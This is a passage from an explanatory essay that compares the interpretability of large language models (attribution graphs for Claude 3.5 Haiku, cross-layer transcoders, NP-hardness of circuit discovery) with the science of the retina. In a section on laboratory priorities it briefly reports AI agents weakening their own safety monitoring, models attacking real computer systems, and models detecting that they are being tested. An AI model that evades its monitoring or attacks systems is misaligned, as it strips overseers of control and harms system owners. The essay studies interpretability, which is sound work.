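Ordinary commercial models are far larger, and nobody designed them to be easy to read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), describes the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph for a single prompt:

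1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's ordinary layers of units. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the model on a prompt, and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's.
3. Keep the model's attention fixed as it was on that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
5. Remove the parts that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
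6. Test the resulting account by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker route runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

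The method also showed, to the team's surprise, that when the model was asked for a rhyming couplet, it often activated features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. These features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the most direct available measure of how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain, but it is rough because the team chose the prompts and judged the results itself. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

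The transcoder is one source of the gap. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers with the transcoder, without error nodes, and the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They had left out cases where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the predictions were harder than those in typical text. Adding the error nodes makes the match exact on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

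Ameisen and colleagues describe several other things that the graphs leave out:

- **Attention.** If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model looked there because the word before it was "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise omits how the model identified the right answer.
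- **Unusual inputs.** When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters and misspellings, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what led to the refusal.
- **Inactive features.** A feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and which familiar names turn off. A graph of active features does not show them when they are off.
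- **General concepts.** The team collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, which is an example of feature splitting.

Removing nodes to simplify a graph typically makes it ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A graph covers only one prompt, whereas a wiring diagram should apply to all of them. Ameisen and colleagues can also calculate prompt-independent weights between features, which they describe as an estimate of a "connectome" of the replacement model. They found it mostly hard to understand. It worked best for addition, where a feature for numbers ending in 5 receives input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Because they could test every possible sum, they also discovered that they had mislabelled several features when relying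 on text examples alone. They suspect that such mistakes are more common where no full test is possible.

Like other transcoders, a cross-layer transcoder may also follow a different procedure from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical network whose procedure is known. A cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, so it can turn a chain from A to B to C into separate links from A to B and from A to C. The outputs stay the same, but the graph no longer shows that C depends on B. The usual penalty for using many features can encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. The swap from Texas to California helps guard against this error because it intervenes on the intermediate step in the original model.

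### How the laboratories judge the programme

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the main groups in the field, had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now picks problems that matter for making AI safe and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited an influential example, Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. The change is notable because Nanda had led the work on modular addition, one of the clearest successes of the older approach.

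Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation now, including attacks on real computer systems.

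These decisions are weaker evidence against full explanation than they may appear, because Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgent needs, and a team can postpone a goal without believing it is impossible. They do suggest that neither laboratory expects a full explanation of a leading model soon enough to rely on it. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, though this does not show what internal analysis the company had tried.

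The newer tools often aim to read what a model represents at some point, not to explain how it got there. One of them, the Jacobian lens, is named after a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate a middle layer's activations into recognisable concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. A tool like this could be enough to catch a model hiding something, but for the Dallas prompt it might reveal "Texas" without showing which weights turned Dallas into Texas.

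Some researchers have become more cautious, but Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up too early on reading models' own units. He thinks the last layer of InceptionV1 was unreadable because of flaws in its design and weak tools, not because of superposition, the usual explanation. He reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret in versions with ordinary design improvements, compared with almost none in the original. He also believes that people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

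Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* calls the work controversial. If he is right, researchers could read weights between the model's own units without training a replacement, which will make the next steps much easier. But labelling units does not by itself explain behaviour. Anatomists have a nearly complete list of the retina's cell types and still do not know what many of them compute. Similarly, ARC had good descriptions of some units in the 432-parameter network but could not derive the network's accuracy from them.

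### The standard model of the retina

Meister's view that retinal science is nearly complete depends on a different measure of success. The abstract of a talk on the site World Wide sets out the same position. It describes a consensus "standard model" that connects findings from the physics of molecules through cells and circuits to what people can see, supported by a theory of why the retina processes images this way. According to the abstract, most new findings fit the model, and major revisions "seem increasingly unlikely".

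The standard model offers a small set of parts for explaining named types of response. If a ganglion cell responds to fine patterns as they shift, as the cat's Y-cells do, a physiologist can look for bipolar cells that cut off weak signals. If the cell prefers one direction of motion, she can look for inhibition from starburst cells. She has explained the response once she identifies the parts that produce it and shows with drugs, recordings or genetic changes that they are needed. She doesn't have to account separately for the cell's response to every possible image.

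The model is also a shared baseline for judging new findings, as it was for Meister's three reviewers. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent. Lindsey and colleagues call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right basic concepts.

Success in either field would require more than accurate prediction. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to work out the forces, its results implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. The essay argues that a theory should be short enough for a person to run in their head. The retina's standard model comes close to meeting that standard for many responses, but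 Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a faithful description of Haiku would need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" even for simple prompts.

### Each system on the other's test

If researchers judged language models as they judge the retina, by choosing a named behaviour, finding a circuit that produces it and showing that the circuit matters, they could already claim to have explained a good deal. The accounts of how models close a string, count brackets and find a state capital all meet this standard, at least in part. Full access also makes the work much faster. Lindsey and colleagues usually had a clear overall picture of a successful graph within one or two hours, and then needed more time to check it, whereas nearly 60 years passed between the discovery of direction-selective cells in the rabbit and the glutamate recordings of 2022.

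However, a retinal explanation usually covers more cases. The account of starburst inhibition applies to a whole type of ganglion cell, to many moving objects and to more than one species. The Dallas graph applies to one sentence, although the same steps appear for Oakland and Sacramento. The bracket circuit comes closer to the retinal standard, because researchers used it to predict correctly what the model would do with new inputs.

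Physiologists also accept explanations that interpretability researchers might call incomplete. They consider direction selectivity a success even though several mechanisms contribute to it and their importance changes with the stimulus. They could not call it solved if they had to list every contribution to every response. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found parallel mechanisms in a language model for almost every prompt they investigated.

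Retinal physiologists would find a test like the language model's difficult. They would have to explain the mechanism behind each response to clips of natural scenes, in ganglion cells of every type. They would probably do well on some types and badly on others, since Virgili and Marre report that the standard model sometimes fails on natural scenes.

There is still less to explain in the retina, because the mouse retina sends all its output to the brain through about 40 types of ganglion cell, which physiologists can study one by one. A language model has no such list of behaviours. People can ask it to write a poem, do a sum or fix a program, and each request can use different features. A quarter of prompts therefore means a quarter of those the team happened to try, and nobody knows how many distinct procedures the rest would reveal.

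The retinal connectome and the 432-parameter network fail ARC's test for different reasons. An anatomist could not estimate from a connectome alone how often a direction-selective cell would respond more strongly to the wrong direction. The map does not contain the strengths and timing of the signals, so it leaves the cell's function underdetermined. ARC has every number in the 432-parameter network and can measure its accuracy as precisely as it likes by running it, but the network's function is still unexplained because ARC cannot derive that accuracy efficiently from the weights.

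## Why complete access need not yield an explanation

ARC may yet explain its 432-parameter network with better methods, but there are four reasons to think that full access does not guarantee an explanation. Several explanations may fit a network equally well. A good one may take too long to find. Even the shortest may be too long for a person to use. And the weights may not contain everything needed for an explanation.

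### Several explanations for one network

Interpretability researchers usually work in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then work out what it does, as Gao and colleagues did with quotation marks. Others start with a procedure that would do the task and look for it in the network, as ARC did with the task of finding the second-largest number. Either way, they hope their tests will rule out every candidate explanation but one, but the usual tests often leave several.

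A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units. The output unit fires when the hidden units' contributions add up to more than 0.5. This happens when exactly one input is 1, so the network computes XOR.

| Hidden unit | Contribution to the output | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
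| B | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | −2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a circuit passes the test if it gives the right output on all four input combinations while the other hidden units are silent. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden units, six pass. Two of these, A with B and C with D, are as small as possible. They share no hidden units and follow different procedures. A and B each detect one input without the other, whereas C counts the inputs and D cancels the count when it reaches two.

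Deleting single units does not reveal which procedure is the right one. The network still computes XOR when any one of A, B or C is deleted, but it fails when D is deleted. An experimenter might conclude that D is essential, although A and B alone can compute XOR.

Even a single circuit can have several logical readings. If activity in A means "true", A computes "x₁ and not x₂". If silence means "true", A computes "x₂ or not x₁", and the output unit's role changes to match. The same choice exists for B, so the circuit has four readings.

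In 2025, researchers trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several procedures matched the network's activity, and one procedure could match different parts of the network. A complete search is possible only in tiny networks, so nobody knows how many different explanations fit a language model.

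The function is not underdetermined in these cases. The researcher's difficulty is in deciding which part of the calculation counts as the explanation.

One reply is to set a stricter test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its intermediate activations layer by layer, a standard they call explanatory faithfulness. Neither two-unit circuit meets this standard, because each leaves out some of the network's activity. The account that does meet it is that the network adds two procedures together. That description is short for four units, but in a large model a rule against leaving anything out could make the explanation almost as long as a full description of the network. The stricter test also does not settle whether activity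 or silence means "true".

Another reply is that several valid explanations may be good enough. Physiologists already accept more than one mechanism for direction selectivity. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works.

However, two accounts that agree on every tested input can disagree on other inputs. If both inputs to the small network are 0.4, A and B are silent, so anyone who relied on the circuit made of A and B would expect no output. But C contributes 0.8, D contributes nothing, and the network fires. It is therefore reasonable to accept several explanations for the kinds of input on which researchers have compared them, but risky to do so for other kinds.

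### The cost of finding a small circuit

A researcher who would accept any circuit that passes the test still has to find one. A layer of 4,096 units contains 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sets of units, or about 10¹²³³, which is too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether there is always a faster method than trying every set.

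One of their theorems is about finding a small circuit in a multi-layer perceptron (a network in which each layer feeds the next). Given one input x and a number u, the problem is to find a circuit of at most u units that by itself gives the same output on x as the whole network, or to report that there is none. They prove that this problem is NP-complete.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The theorem therefore means that no method can quickly solve every case of the circuit problem unless P = NP.

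The proof turns a famous hard problem, finding a clique, into a question about a network. A clique is a group of people who are all friends with one another. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

Adolfi and colleagues build a network to search for k people who are all friends with one another. It has an input unit, a unit for each person, a unit for each friendship and an output unit. The input unit switches on all the person units. A friendship unit fires only if the units for both friends are on. The output unit fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units fire, because a group of k mutual friends has that many friendships.

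Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev have four friendships among them and k is 3. The network has ten units. If Ana, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, it contains a working circuit of eight units: the input, the three people, their three friendships and the output. If the four friendships instead form a ring, any three of them involve all four people, so the smallest working circuit has nine units. A fast method for finding small circuits could therefore be used to find cliques quickly.

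The network in this proof has four layers however many people it represents, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove it either, because under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units, or any chosen percentage, of the smallest.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe this, but the question was still open in December 2026. OpenAI's AI had refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that October. The hypothesis stated that every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, needs a time of at least 2 to the power cn, for some constant c above zero.

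According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The method is far from polynomial time and does not cover NP problems in general, so the refutation does not change the circuit theorem.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the case for some of the other results. To show that shallow networks remain hard, Adolfi and colleagues use a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Roughly, it states that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in a network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if this assumption were false, 3-SAT could be solved faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed. The hypothesis was therefore a reason to believe the assumption.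 Its refutation removes that reason but does not show that the assumption is false.

The refutation changes nothing in practice for circuit search. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the method's own settings that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

#### Hard questions and easy ones

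Adolfi and colleagues analysed many other questions about circuits, and some are easy. The table compares questions about one known input with the same questions about all possible inputs.

| Question about the network | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit of at most u units gives the same output by itself? | NP-complete | Complete for a class thought to be harder than NP |
| Which set of at most u units changes the output when deleted? | NP-complete | At least as hard as any problem in NP |
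| How many circuits of a given size would work? | Complete for a class of hard counting problems | At least as hard |
| Which circuit works, and which one of its units can it not lose? | Quick | Open |

The last question is quick to answer because it is much less demanding. A researcher can delete units one at a time until the output changes. Restoring the last deleted unit gives a circuit that works and cannot lose that unit, though it may still contain any number of useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which deletes components whose loss makes little difference, succeeds because it is suited to this easier problem.

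It is also quick to find units that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example of something else. Labelling units is therefore much easier than finding the smallest circuit that uses them.

The best reply to the hardness results is that they concern the worst case. Networks built to encode friendships are very different from networks trained on text, and people regularly solve large instances of NP-complete problems using programs such as SAT solvers. Because the one-input circuit problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a form these solvers accept. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) even argues that, apart from breaking codes, few practical tasks would still need P = NP.

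Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the model. The disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods can also disagree when a network contains two good circuits, like A with B and C with D. A network with many spare circuits could be easy to search and still have no single explanation.

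Some failures occur even when an exhaustive search is feasible. ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, and a laptop could test all 65,536 subsets of them. ARC's obstacle was describing what the units do together.

### Whether a short description exists

That obstacle may be permanent if the network's behaviour has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this is likely for networks that do complicated things. Their reasoning has three premises:

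1. People understand something only when they have a compact description of it.
2. A trained network gets most of its information from the world, and much of that information is a mass of particulars.
3. Particulars cannot be compressed without losing what makes the network perform well.

The second premise rests on examples such as balloons. An adult knows that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

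Tasks differ in how far they can be compressed into rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have tried for centuries to reduce Go to rules, without much success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the useful rules of Go form a long tail, so someone who knows a few of them still lacks most of what matters.

They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. By 2019 researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even those smaller networks were not readable. At two bytes each, 100,000 parameters take up 200 kilobytes, as much as roughly 200 paragraphs of text.

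By contrast, a programmer can define and train such a network in fewer than 100 lines of code. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the architecture, the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the learning rule currently explain more than the weights do. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. He argues that if such a short explanation worked, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

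Hendrycks adds that a summary tends to lose rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the components they had identified performed less well. Hendrycks would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules, by finding and adjusting patterns of activity across many units.

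#### Size, facts and procedures

The size of a network's file sets only an upper limit on how long a description of the network must be. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. A table of its connections would have 25 million entries, but six numbers describe its state at any moment. Trained networks can also be redundant. Hendrycks himself notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers.

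A network that generalises to new inputs must also have found some regularity in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat structure and compressibility as the same thing, and note that networks trained on randomised data can memorise it but never learn to generalise. If they are right, whatever lets a model generalise is compressible to some extent. A person might still be unable to understand the compressed version, just as a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to read.

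Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this gap. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Nobody has proved it, so the best evidence for it is the regular structure that researchers have already found.

That evidence is better than it was in 2019. Lillicrap and Kording proposed a demanding test of understanding: people should be able to write a powerful network directly instead of training it. Cammarata and Olah's team did this for one small part of an image classifier, the curve detectors. The formula for modular addition is another short description that works. Given these results, Hendrycks's verdict that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, though none of them covers a whole large model.

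The argument from length is much stronger for facts than for procedures. A telephone directory can't be summarized briefly, but one sentence can explain how to look up a name in it. A language model may likewise store millions of facts and still retrieve them by a method that a person can describe. Go may be a harder case, because knowing many rare particulars seems to be part of the skill itself.

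A short training program also explains less than Lillicrap and Kording suggest. It explains why a network is good at its task, but often not how the network does it. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their fly models with the same code, and a reader of that code could not have predicted which models would prefer upward motion and which downward. A reader of Gao and colleagues' training code could not have predicted the bracket averaging they found in their model's circuit either.

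### Design information outside the weights

If the architecture and training do explain a good deal, it matters where they are recorded. In reply to Patel's comparison of weights with connectomes, Marblestone argues that a brain's wiring contains its architecture and the pathways for its learning signals, which tell other cells when and how to change. In an artificial network, the architecture and objective are in computer code, separate from the weights. A connectome might therefore reveal something that a file of weights does not.

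For example, a language model's weights contain no record of whether its training rewarded predicting the next word, pleasing human judges or passing automatic tests, though a researcher might guess from the model's behaviour. A complete map of a brain, by contrast, would include the connections of the cells that deliver a reward signal.

Lillicrap and Kording, who thank Marblestone in their paper, recommend a similar use of connectomes. They would look for large-scale anatomy and repeated patterns of connection, which are probably specified by genes, and pay less attention to exactly which neuron connects to which, since much of that wiring is probably learned.

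The argument is a good reason not to treat a connectome as merely an inferior version of a weight file. But the missing information about an artificial network is usually available to its developer, who has the code and the training data. The developer can also change the objective, train the network again and compare the results, which no neuroscientist can do with evolution. Researchers who download a model's weights have full access to the network but often not to its training history, because many companies publish the weights without the data.

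A map of learning pathways would show that a cell sends branches to a region, but not that its signal strengthens synapses there. Neuroscientists would need recordings to establish that, as they did to establish whether retinal synapses were excitatory or inhibitory.

The argument is weaker still for the adult retina. Evolution and development produced its wiring, and a map of the finished tissue does not record either process. The starburst synapses that Briggman and colleagues counted are strikingly well organized, but the images do not show what guided each dendrite to the right partners. The dopamine that some retinal cells release around dawn adapts the retina to daylight, but is not known to train it to perform a task.

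### A retina with every parameter known

Suppose neuroscientists had a complete retinal connectome, with the sign, strength and timing of every connection, the properties of every cell and the rules for how all of these change. They could then simulate the retina exactly, and its responses would no longer be underdetermined.

Researchers with a complete simulation of the retina would still face more than one explanation of direction selectivity, because the retina combines several mechanisms to produce it. If they searched the simulation for a sufficient circuit, they might find one that relies on asymmetric inhibition and another that relies on acetylcholine. They could at least measure how much each mechanism contributes to the response to any stimulus, which physiologists can now do only with drugs and genetically altered mice.

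The search would still be hard in principle. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, modelled the task of understanding a circuit and proved that it is computationally hard even without the practical obstacles neuroscientists face, and that accepting an approximate answer does not make it tractable. But these results too concern the general case, and cell types make the retina an unusually favourable one. Searching among 130 types instead of 100,000 cells would leave 2¹³⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁹. That is still too many to try, but only a few types connect to any given ganglion cell. With 20 candidate types there are about a million sets, which a computer could test.

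The length of an explanation would be less of a problem for the retina than for a language model. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains have compact descriptions like those of gases, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable whereas each brain cell may be unique. In the retina, though, one description roughly covers all the cells of a type. The instructions for building the retina also have to fit in the genome. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the genome holds at most 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) for the whole body, which is far more than a paragraph, but most of it has nothing to do with the retina. They also allow that brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. Responses to natural scenes might still need a long description, since many cell types contribute at once and their behaviour depends on recent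 visual input.

The missing history would matter only for some questions. Knowing every parameter in the retina would be enough to work out how a ganglion cell comes to respond to a dark, expanding shape, but not why evolution favoured that response. It also would not be enough to explain why the mouse flees from the shape or to determine the cell's role in behaviour, because the brain makes the decision to flee.
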